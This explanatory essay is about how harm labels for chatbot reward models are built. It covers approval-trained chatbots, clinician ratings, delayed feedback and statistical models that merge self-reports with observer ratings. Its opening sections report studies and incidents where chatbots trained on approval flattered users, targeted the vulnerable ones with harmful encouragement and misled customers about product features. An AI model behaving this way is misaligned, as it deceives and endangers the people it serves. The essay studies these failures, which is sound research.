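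In late April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing the update within days because it had made the chatbot too flattering. OpenAI later said that the new version validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. Among other changes, the company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check.

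Tests on a small group of users before the launch had looked good. Some outside expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway. The testers couldn't quantify the problem, and the approval figures didn't show it. Because OpenAI changed several things at once, the episode doesn't show how much of the flattery came from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

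### Training on simulated users

In 2024, Marcus Williams and colleagues isolated the effect of approval by training small language models only on feedback from simulated users. Another language model generated the feedback. In one setting, called Therapy Talk, the simulated users described personal problems such as a temptation to use drugs, and some preferred answers that encouraged what they already wanted to do. The chatbots learned to encourage them. Even when only 2% of users could be won over this way, the chatbots learned to identify them and treat everyone else normally. Adding safety data to the training or filtering out bad answers helped in some cases but made the manipulation subtler in others.

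The simulation assumed that some users would reward harmful advice, so it can't show how many real users would. It does show that a chatbot can behave well with 98% of users and badly with the other 2%. Average approval would hide this, and so would a spot check of a few dozen conversations.

*Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens, 2026) repeated the experiment with 11 models of 0.5 billion to 14 billion parameters. Each model wrote five replies to a message, another model predicted how satisfied the user would be with each one, and training made the higher-scoring replies more likely. Half of the users sought approval for something harmful or wanted their opinions confirmed, and the other half were more cautious or open-minded. A separate judge then rated how far each reply encouraged the harm or echoed the user's politics, and the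 researchers compared those ratings between the two groups.

In one conversation, an aspiring model asked whether to start smoking to stay thin, and the trained chatbot replied, "Go for it!" A stressed new parent who was wary of smoking got sensible suggestions about managing stress.

Whether larger models exploited the vulnerable users more or less depended on the setting. In Therapy Talk, larger models did so less, with a rank correlation of −0.84 between size and exploitation. They did so more when a general-purpose chatbot gave advice about similar behaviour (0.81) and on political questions (0.72).

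To find out why, Eshuijs and colleagues changed the general advice setting step by step until it resembled Therapy Talk. Telling the chatbot that it was a therapist was enough to remove the link between size and exploitation. The protective effect of size returned to near its original level only when the researchers also explicitly stated the users' vulnerability and removed the differences in writing style between the two groups. Larger models seem better at following an explicit warning that a user is vulnerable, but also better at detecting from her tone that she wants approval.

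Safety training also mattered. Two models of about 7 billion parameters without safety training exploited vulnerable users in Therapy Talk about as much as the smallest chatbots did. Yet the researchers couldn't predict from a chatbot's initial behavior whether it would end up exploiting users. Three models in one family showed no sign of exploitation at first, but one of them ended up worse than the two smallest.

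All of these models are small by current standards, and nobody knows whether the pattern holds for the largest ones. The users were again simulated. But a developer who tested a chatbot only as a therapist could easily conclude that training on approval was safe, then release it as a general assistant, the role in which most people would ask it for advice.

The experiments also show that a chatbot can earn approval without causing harm. In Therapy Talk, larger models earned high scores without encouraging anyone's drug use. In both advice settings, asking the user a question raised predicted satisfaction, while flat refusals and referrals to a professional lowered it. A chatbot trained on approval will therefore tend to stop referring people to professionals, even when they need it.

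### Chatbots tuned on clinicians' ratings

The alternative is to let professionals decide what a good answer is. In October 2025, OpenAI described an update to GPT-5 that it had developed with more than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and other clinicians. They helped define how ChatGPT should respond to signs of psychosis or mania, suicidal thoughts and self-harm, and heavy emotional reliance on the chatbot. They also wrote ideal answers and rated more than 1,800 answers from different versions of the system. By their ratings, the updated model gave 39% to 52% fewer undesirable answers than GPT-4o, depending on the topic.

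Automated grading also showed improvement. In difficult test conversations about suicide and self-harm, the grader rated 91% of the updated model's answers as following OpenAI's guidelines, up from 77% for the previous version of GPT-5. OpenAI reported these figures about its own product, and they measure compliance with the guidelines, not whether users were better off.

The clinicians agreed with one another about 71% to 77% of the time, partly by chance. If they called 70% of the answers acceptable, for example, chance alone would produce 58% agreement, and an observed 74% would mean a Cohen's kappa of only 0.38. That is modest for trained people applying guidelines that their own profession helped to write. Random disagreement of this size isn't a serious problem when comparing two models over hundreds of answers, but it matters more if developers train on each rating separately, since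 another clinician would have given the opposite verdict on about one in four answers.

Clinicians reading a transcript can judge whether an answer took a suicidal remark seriously, avoided endorsing a delusion or suggested a suitable service. But the transcript doesn't show them how the person felt while reading the answer, whether she had left out the worst of her problems, or what she did afterward. In an ordinary appointment, a psychiatrist can hear a flat voice, ask a follow-up question and see the patient again.

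Sharma and colleagues found groups of conversations in which people in acute crisis refused, often angrily, to call any helpline and said the chatbot was the only one they would talk to. A clinician rating such a transcript might reasonably approve of an answer that repeats the helpline number. The person might then call it an hour later, or might give up on the only conversation they were willing to have. In either case the transcript ends with the suggestion and no reply, so the rating would be the same.

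Clinicians here produce a standard of care, which is closer to a judgement about the chatbot's conduct than to a harm label. It is useful for judging conduct because a person having a manic episode may love an answer that endorses her plan to spend her savings, and her approval is a poor reason for the chatbot to endorse it. But a developer who wants to know whether such conversations leave users less distressed has to ask the users.

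### Asking again later

In a delayed report, people evaluate an answer after they have had time to see what came of it. Bejar's team at Facebook had a simple version, concluding that the best measure of a support tool was to ask, "Did you get help with what you needed?" Sharma and colleagues suggest training chatbots on long-term outcomes and having them check in with users periodically, but did not test either idea.

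The most direct test is *RLHS* (2025), in which Kaiqu Liang and colleagues compared immediate and delayed feedback for chatbots that gave advice about products, restaurants and online courses. Chatbots trained on immediate ratings learned to make customers optimistic, for example by implying that a product had a feature it lacked. Customers were satisfied with the advice but often bought something that didn't meet their needs. Other chatbots were trained on ratings given after the rater had seen a simulated outcome of the customer's choice. These chatbots served people better, including in a study with human participants.

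This is good evidence that the timing of feedback matters, but buying a television is an easy case because the buyer soon finds out whether it has the feature she wanted, and if it doesn't, there is little doubt that the advice was to blame. If the excluded worker feels worse a month after asking a chatbot for help, the cause could be the message it drafted, a change in her shift or the time of year.

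Developers can deal with other causes by randomly assigning users to two versions of a chatbot and comparing their later reports. The groups have to be large. Suppose one version leaves people 0.2 points less lonely on a 10-point scale, and individual scores have a standard deviation of 2.5. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, the developer needs about

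2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2.5²/0.2² = 2,450

people in each group. If one user in ten answers the follow-up, that means contacting 24,500 people per group. A large company can easily do this to choose between two versions before release. It is much harder to use the same reports to score individual answers during training, because the effect of one answer on one person's month is tiny compared with everything else that happens to her.

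Such comparisons can give a less favourable picture than approval does. Sharma and colleagues cite two randomised trials of the psychological effects of AI use, and neither found a discernible long-term benefit to well-being. According to the title of one, people also readily follow AI's personal advice.

Missing answers can also bias the results. Someone whom a chatbot talked into leaving her husband may have deleted the app, and someone in a psychiatric ward is unlikely to fill in a survey. If harmed users drop out more often, the version that harms more people can get the better average rating. Randomly assigning users to versions does not prevent this, but a developer can at least check whether one group answers less often than the other.

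Asking users later also doesn't help when they never discover the mistake. People find out when advice about a television was bad, but a worker who wrongly believes her colleagues are conspiring against her can take every silence at lunch as confirmation. Six months later, she may still say that the chatbot was the only one who told her the truth. Someone would have to talk to her colleagues to find the error.

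## Statistical models that combine self-reports and observer ratings

When a worker reports severe loneliness and an observer sees little sign of it, the developer still needs one harm label. Averaging the two ratings treats a rating that reflects 40% of a change in distress as if it reflected all of it. A better method is to model how each rating probably arises from the worker's distress, then use that model to estimate the distress from the ratings. Statisticians call the distress a latent variable, a quantity they can't observe directly and instead infer from several imperfect measurements.

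### Working backwards from two ratings

Let s be the severity of the worker's felt distress, R her own report and O the observer's rating. The simplest useful model is

R = s + b + error

O = a + g × s + error

Here b is the average amount by which people in her position overstate their distress, a is the rating observers give to someone with no distress, and g is visibility. The errors are random and average zero.

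Suppose distress among excluded workers has a mean of 5 and a variance of 4. This worker reports 9, and the observer rates her 3. For self-reports, b is 1 and the error variance is 1. For observers, a is 1, g is 0.4 and the error variance is 0.64. Her report implies a distress of 9 − 1 = 8, and the observer's rating implies (3 − 1)/0.4 = 5.

These two figures don't deserve equal weight. Dividing the observer's rating by 0.4 also magnifies its error, so the error variance rises from 0.64 to 0.64/0.4², or 4. The usual weight is the precision, which is 1 divided by the error variance. Her report has a precision of 1 and the observer's rating 0.25. The general knowledge that such workers average 5 counts as a third piece of evidence, also with a precision of 0.25. The combined estimate is

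(1 × 8 + 0.25 × 5 + 0.25 × 5)/(1 + 0.25 + 0.25) = 7

with a variance of 1/1.5, or 0.67. A plain average of the raw ratings would give 6.

The observer's raw ratings contain less random error than the worker's (0.64 versus 1), so a developer who looked only at consistency would trust the observer more. Weighting the raw ratings by consistency, without correcting for b, a and g, gives an estimate of about 5.3.

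The third piece of evidence pulls every estimate towards 5. This makes the estimates more accurate on average, but they slightly understate the harm to people who suffer far more than most. A worker whose distress is really 10 would get an estimate of about 9.2 on average.

### Where the corrections come from

The developer doesn't know the values of b, a and g, and may not be able to determine them from the ratings alone, even with an unlimited number of cases. Statisticians call this the problem of identification.

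Two ratings per worker provide two variances and one covariance. In the example, self-reports have a variance of 5, observer ratings have a variance of 1.28, and their covariance is 1.6. The model has four unknowns, which are the variance of distress, the visibility and the two error variances, so many combinations of values fit these three numbers perfectly. The table shows three of them, with b and the average distress held fixed and a adjusted so that observers' average rating stays the same.

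| | Variance of distress | Visibility | Error variance of self-reports | Error variance of observers | Estimate for this worker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-reports have no random error | 5 | 0.32 | 0 | 0.77 | 8 |
| The original example | 4 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.64 | 7 |
| Observers have no random error | 2 | 0.8 | 3 | 0 | 5 |

Collecting ratings from another million workers would not narrow this range. The developer would know the three facts more precisely, but all three rows would still fit them.

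A third measure can solve the problem if its errors are independent of the errors in the other two. Suppose the developer also records each worker's later sick leave. That adds two unknowns (how strongly sick leave depends on distress, and its error variance) but three facts, so there are now six of each. Visibility is then

g = covariance of observer ratings with sick leave / covariance of self-reports with sick leave

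If the two covariances are 0.8 and 2, visibility is 0.4, and the other two rows of the table drop out.

A second observer who sees the same cues does not provide an independent third measure. Suppose two crowd workers read the same description, and each one's ratings have an error variance of 0.64, of which 0.5 comes from what the description leaves out. This shared error raises the covariance between their ratings from 0.64 to 1.14. A model that assumes independent errors attributes the added agreement to accuracy. It estimates visibility at 0.71 (true value 0.4) and the error variance of self-reports at 2.75 (true value 1). It then gives each observer's rating about ten times as much weight as the self-report.

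Sick leave is a better candidate but an imperfect one. A worker who hides her distress from colleagues may also go to work when she is unwell, so observers' ratings and attendance records would miss the same people. A sick note may also depend on what she told her doctor, so its errors would be correlated with those in her self-report. Stress hormones avoid both problems but are probably only weakly correlated with loneliness. Both covariances in the formula would then be close to zero, and chance could easily double their ratio.

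Even a good third measure can't reveal b, the bias shared by all the workers' reports. If every worker overstates her distress by one point, the ratings are the same as if everyone were one point more distressed. A constant b cancels out when the planner compares two plans that both isolate someone, but it matters when the planner compares isolation with a sprained wrist.

### Raters who sort cases into categories

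Many harm labels are categories, such as "severe" or "not severe". In 1979, Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a method for combining such judgements when nobody knows the right answers. It starts with a guess at those answers, such as the majority vote, and estimates how often each rater departs from it. It then uses each rater's error rates to revise the guess, and repeats both steps until the results stop changing.

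Suppose 30% of excluded workers suffer severe distress. Workers' own answers are right 90% of the time, whether or not they suffer it. Observers notice only 40% of severe cases, but they wrongly call just 5% of the others severe. If a worker says her distress is severe and one observer disagrees, the odds that she is right are

(0.3/0.7) × (0.9/0.1) × (0.6/0.95) = 2.4

which is a probability of 71%. If a second observer also disagrees, the probability is 61%, although the majority vote has gone against her.

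With ten observers who all disagree with the worker, the same calculation gives 4%. That would be right if each had gathered their own evidence. If they all read the same three sentences, they supply little more information than one observer does, and the probability should stay close to 71%. Dawid and Skene's method assumes that raters' errors are independent, so if a developer buys more crowd ratings per case, those ratings can outweigh the worker's report even when they add little information.

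The method also assumes that each rater judges many cases. An excluded worker judges only her own case, so the developer can't estimate her error rates from the data and has to treat all self-reporters as a single rater. This gives careful and careless workers the same weight.

Vikas Raykar and colleagues extended the approach in 2010. Their method estimates the raters' errors while training the model that predicts the label, so the features of a case also count as evidence about its label. In its basic form, the method assumes that a rater is equally accurate on every kind of case. Observers who notice 90% of severe injuries but only 40% of severe loneliness would get a single rate in between. The method would then treat an observer's "not severe" rating as stronger evidence against severe loneliness than it is. A developer can give observers separate error rates for physical and emotional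 harm, but this requires more data and, again, a third measure for each.

Versions of these methods suit chatbot training, where many people rate many answers. However, no published reward model seems to combine people's own reports of harm with observers' ratings of the same harm.

### Choosing informants who see different things

The methods so far apply to raters who have already been chosen. In 2003, Kraemer and colleagues argued that researchers should choose informants who differ in known ways. They compared informants to navigation satellites, which can locate a building only if they are in different places. Informants can differ in context, such as home or work, and in perspective, meaning whether they report on themselves or someone else. A researcher needs at least three informants to cover two contexts and two perspectives, such as the excluded worker, her sister and a colleague.

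The researcher then runs a principal component analysis, which replaces the three ratings with three uncorrelated weighted sums. If the informants are well chosen, the first sum adds all three ratings and measures the person's condition. The second measures the difference between home and work, and the third measures the difference between the person's own view and other people's.

*Integrating multi-informant reports of youth mental health* (Charamut, Racz and colleagues, 2022) tested the method on 134 adolescents aged 14 and 15. The adolescents and their parents answered six questionnaires about the adolescents' social anxiety, depression and related problems. Untrained strangers answered the same questionnaires after watching recordings of the adolescents interacting with research staff who played unfamiliar peers.

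The analysis gave strangers' ratings more influence for anxiety in social interactions, where they had more to observe, than for depression. For anxiety, the ratings' correlations with the first component were 0.79 for the adolescent, 0.74 for the parent and 0.68 for the stranger. For depression, they were 0.82, 0.79 and 0.23. This difference looks sensible, but the method gives more influence to informants who agree with the others, so it would also reduce the influence of a lone informant who was right.

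The first component correlated at 0.51 with trained raters' scores for the adolescents' anxiety. Part of this correlation probably arises because the strangers and the trained raters saw the same interactions.

The third component, the gap between the adolescents' own view and other people's, had almost no correlation with the trained raters' anxiety scores (0.02). But adolescents who reported more problems than others saw in them also tended to say they felt more tense at rest. They may have felt tension that nobody else could see. But since the tension score is also a self-report, they may instead give high ratings on any question they are asked.

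The pattern of the components is weak evidence of what they measure, because whenever three ratings all correlate positively, the first component adds them together and the other two contrast some informants with others, whatever the reason for the disagreement. Charamut and colleagues warn that naming a component doesn't show what it measures, which is why they compared the components with outside measures.

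### Separating the person from the rater

Principal components have no place for random error, and they ignore the individual questions. Soland and Kuhfeld (2021), in *Examining the performance of the trifactor model for multiple raters*, study a model that deals with both, which Bauer and colleagues introduced in 2013. In the trifactor model, an informant's tendency to say yes to a question is

starting level + λ₁ × C + λ₂ × P + λ₃ × S

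C is the common factor, which affects every informant's answers about the person. P is the perspective factor, which affects all of one informant's answers. S is a factor specific to one question, and it affects every informant's answer to that question. Each λ is a loading, which sets how strongly a factor influences the answer. In the basic version, the three kinds of factor are uncorrelated.

Bauer and colleagues fitted the model to data on 1,080 children and adolescents aged 2 to 18, many of whom had an alcoholic parent. Mothers and fathers each answered 13 yes-or-no questions about the child's negative feelings. The table gives the standardised loadings for five of these questions.

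| Question about the child | Common factor | Parent's perspective | Specific to the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sad or depressed | 0.64 | 0.51 | 0.00 |
| Lonely | 0.52 | 0.39 | 0.50 |
| Worries | 0.35 | 0.63 | 0.43 |
| Nervous or tense | 0.27 | 0.59 | 0.67 |
| Has to be perfect | 0.08 | 0.50 | 0.58 |

Squaring a loading gives roughly the share of variation that the factor explains. The parents' shared view explains 41% of the variation for sadness but only 12% for worry, where each parent's own perspective explains 40%. A developer could use such figures to drop questions like the one about perfection, whose answers strongly reflect the individual parent's perspective and almost nothing of the parents' shared view of the child.

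The model can also include reasons why raters differ. Children of a parent with a history of depression scored 0.32 standard deviations higher on the common factor, so both parents tended to see more distress in them. That parent's perspective factor was also 0.53 higher. Bauer and colleagues interpret the second figure as bias, but it could also mean that people who have been depressed recognise it sooner in their children, which would produce the same ratings.

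The choice of method affected the results, as the common factor scores correlated at only 0.79 with a simple average of the two parents' answers. The averages correlated at around 0.5 with each parent's perspective, so they still contained a good deal of it. When the researchers refitted the model to the same families' answers from other ages, the new scores correlated with the old ones at 0.97 or more.

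But even stable scores cannot capture worries that a child hides from both parents. The children did not report on themselves, so the common factor is what mothers and fathers agree on.

### Whether informants use the questions alike

Before combining two people's answers, researchers often check whether the questions work the same way for both, a property called measurement invariance. There are three increasingly strict tests. The first checks whether the same questions belong together for both informants, the second whether each question follows the underlying condition equally closely for both, and the third whether both start saying yes at the same level of severity.

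In the trifactor study, mothers' and fathers' ratings nearly passed all three tests. But at the same level of distress, mothers were more likely to say that the child worries, feels worthless or thinks no one loves them, and fathers were more likely to say that the child fears doing something bad.

Mothers and children differ much more. *Is Parent–Child Disagreement on Child Anxiety Explained by Differences in Measurement Properties?* (Olino, Finsaas and colleagues, 2018) compared mothers' and children's answers about the child's anxiety at ages 9 and 12, with more than 460 mothers and a similar number of children at each age. In the results, only the questions on social anxiety passed all three tests at both ages, although the abstract states that no set of questions did. For general anxiety, mothers and children began saying yes at a similar level of anxiety on just three of nine questions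 at age 9, and on one at age 12. For panic, they differed on all 13 questions at age 12.

Mothers' thresholds were generally higher, so a symptom had to be more severe before they marked it as present. If a mother and daughter both give the daughter a 4, the mother is probably describing a more anxious child. Olino and colleagues conclude that researchers shouldn't compare such scores directly or merge them into one. A developer could instead combine the ratings using a model that gives each informant separate thresholds.

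The test can't show why mothers have higher thresholds. They may notice mild symptoms but think these don't count, or they may not notice them.

### Distress that only one person can report

The trifactor model keeps what informants' reports have in common and sets aside what is unique to each informant. This is a serious problem if only one informant can perceive the harm.

A common factor model can underestimate how much of the variation in self-reports comes from real distress. In a hypothetical case, workers' felt distress has a visible part with a variance of 1 and an uncorrelated hidden part with a variance of 3. Two observers with separate sources of information see only the visible part. The workers report both parts, with a random error variance of 1, so real distress accounts for 80% of the variation in their self-reports. The model estimates 20%, because it counts only the visible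 part, which the self-reports share with the observers' ratings. It includes the hidden distress in the workers' perspective factor, along with their exaggeration, answering habits and memory errors.

This can happen even though the observers' errors are independent and the model has enough measures to be identified. The formula at the start of this section avoided the problem by assuming that everyone shows 40% of their distress, so it would be wrong for a worker who shows 10%.

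In some models, the developer chooses one informant as the reference, defines the condition by that informant's view, and treats every other informant's departure from it as a method effect. A worker's hidden distress counts as distress if she is the reference, and the model then describes what observers miss, but if the observer is the reference, her distress is treated as a method effect specific to her reports. Critics object that the choice of reference can change both the model's fit and its results. For harm labels this is partly an advantage, because the developer has to say what the label is meant to measure. If the target is felt distress, the worker is a good choice of reference, but any exaggeration she shares with other self-reporters then becomes part of the definition of harm.

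Outside evidence, such as later resignations, can show whether the worker's perspective contains real distress. If two groups of workers have the same common factor score, but one reports much more distress than observers see and later resigns more often, the extra distress it reported was probably real. This evidence is weaker if those workers were exaggerating because they already wanted to leave.

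### Disagreement as information

Andres De Los Reyes and three colleagues object to treating disagreement between informants as error. In *Conceptual, methodological, and measurement factors that disqualify use of measurement invariance techniques*, they call for a moratorium on invariance tests across informants in young people's mental health. These tests are meant to check that a measure works the same way under conditions that are irrelevant to what it measures. For example, an applicant's ethnic background should be irrelevant to an exam score, so a question that works differently for one ethnic group is faulty. They argue that whether the informant is a parent or a teacher is relevant, because the two see the child in different places.

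They argue that researchers should find out whether informants disagree because the behaviour differs between settings or because a rater is biased before discarding anything. They think twelve studies should not have run invariance tests, given the earlier evidence. These include the work of Olino and colleagues, the original trifactor study, and the later *Psychometric Models for Scoring Multiple Reporter Assessments* (Curran, Georgeson and colleagues, 2020).

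The best evidence for their view comes from direct observation. When a parent reports disruptive behaviour and the teacher does not, the child tends to be disruptive with the parent and well behaved with other adults. Averaging the two reports would wrongly describe the child as moderately disruptive with both.

Another of their examples is less convincing. Adolescents in acute psychiatric care were especially likely to receive regular antipsychotics or locked-door seclusion when their parents reported serious anxiety or low mood that the adolescents did not confirm. The disagreement may have revealed something about these patients, but staff listen to parents, so the parents' alarm could have led directly to the treatment.

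De Los Reyes and colleagues accept that some disagreement is bias, and they compare the overall question to a civil trial, in which the side with more evidence wins. That is a reasonable way to choose a starting assumption, but in a particular dataset both sources of disagreement are probably present, and a developer has to estimate how much of each there is. A developer can also run an invariance test without discarding any information. If mothers mark a symptom only when it is severe, for whatever reason, a developer needs to know that before adding up their answers.

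The thesis *Bias versus Context Models for Integrating Multi-Informant Reports of Youth Mental Health* applied both the trifactor model and Kraemer's approach to three informants' reports on 134 adolescents. Both fitted satisfactorily, so goodness of fit doesn't decide between them. The thesis also reviewed 47 studies and found that those using Kraemer's approach tended to have more informants, and more often informants from different settings. Some of each model's apparent merits may therefore come from the data researchers apply it to.

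For harm labels, the argument about settings applies most clearly to behaviour and impairment. The worker may be silent in the warehouse and lively at her sister's, so observers in the two places could disagree and both be right. The argument applies less well to how distressed she felt in March, because that is a single quantity and the two people judging it have unequal access to it. In both cases, a developer should store the separate ratings beside the combined estimate, so that the planner can ask the worker again when the ratings differ widely.

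### Adding people who misreport on purpose

The simple model can also allow for strategic reports by assuming two hidden classes of workers. Honest workers report s + b + error, and exaggerators add 3 points to that. The model then calculates how likely each worker is to belong to each class.

Take the same worker, who reported 9 when the observer gave her a 3. Without her report, the best guess at her distress is 5, with a variance of 2. An honest report would then average 6 and an exaggerated one 9, each with a variance of 3. Her 9 is about 4.5 times as likely from an exaggerator as from an honest worker. If 10% of workers exaggerate, the probability that she is one of them rises to 33%. Her estimate is 7 if she is honest and 5 if she is not, so the combined estimate is

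0.67 × 7 + 0.33 × 5 = 6.3

If she is one of a group with claims pending, half of whom exaggerate, the probability is 82% and the estimate falls to 5.4.

This model is dangerous if the developer forgets that it flags people as suspect when their reports exceed what observers see, which includes everyone with hidden distress. *Combined Approach to Multi-Informant Data Using Latent Factors and Latent Classes* describes an extension of the trifactor model that adds similar hidden classes. Such a model might well find a group who report far more than others see, but the developer would have to work out whether they were lying, unusually sensitive or good at hiding their feelings.

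To get information that the ratings lack, the developer can randomly assign some workers to report anonymously. Both groups should have the same hidden distress on average, so a difference in their average reports must come from anonymity. If 10% of workers exaggerated by 3 points only when named, named reports would average 0.3 points higher, and detecting that difference reliably would take roughly 900 workers in each group. The developer could use the result to adjust for exaggeration on average, but not to identify who exaggerated. Exaggeration and concealment can cancel out in an average, so the developer should also compare the full distributions of reports. Paying for honest answers might reduce strategic reports, but the model would still have to allow for those that remained.

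### From an estimate to a reward model

Using the combined estimate as a training label can bring back the distortion that the statistical model was supposed to remove. This happens because the model pulls estimates towards the average, and the pull is stronger for harms that raters see less clearly.

Suppose only observers' ratings are available, and the developer has corrected them perfectly for visibility. The rating of an emotional harm has a precision of 0.25, the same as the knowledge about average severity, so the estimate moves halfway from the average towards the truth. The rating of a physical injury, with a visibility of 0.8, has a precision of 1, so the estimate moves 80% of the way. If an emotional harm and a physical injury are both 4 points worse than average, the emotional harm gets a label 2 points above average and the injury gets one 3.2 points above. A reward model trained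 on these labels would again give emotional harm too little weight.

One solution is to leave out the pull towards the overall average when making labels. The worker's two corrected ratings, 8 and 5, then give a label of (1 × 8 + 0.25 × 5)/1.25 = 7.4. Such labels are noisier, but the noise has no consistent direction, and the developer can weight each label by its precision. The other solution is to estimate severity and train the model together, as Raykar and colleagues do with categories. Each estimate is then pulled towards the model's prediction for similar cases instead of the overall average.

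Reward models that learn from comparisons need a label for each pair of harms. Suppose the estimate for the worker's exclusion is 7 with a variance of 0.67, and the estimate for another worker's sprained wrist is 6 with a variance of 0.33. The difference is 1 with a variance of 1, so the probability that the exclusion was worse is 84%. The developer can train on 0.84 instead of labeling the exclusion as certainly worse. If there is a 33% chance that the worker exaggerated, the probability drops to 61%.

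These probabilities reflect uncertainty about the labels, but the Bradley–Terry formula converts them into gaps in severity. An exclusion that was certainly 1 point worse and one that was probably 3 points worse could therefore get similar scores. For the warehouse planner, it is safer to train on the estimates themselves and store the uncertainty separately.

The calculated uncertainty is also too small, because it treats the visibility of 0.4 as known. With only two ratings per worker, the same data allowed any estimate from 5 to 8. If the alternative to another such exclusion is a sprained wrist with a severity of 6, the planner should avoid the exclusion when visibility is below about 0.53 and choose it above that. Before collecting more labels, a developer can check whether every plausible visibility leads to the same plan. If so, the two ratings are enough. If not, the money is better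 spent on a third measure than on more crowd workers.
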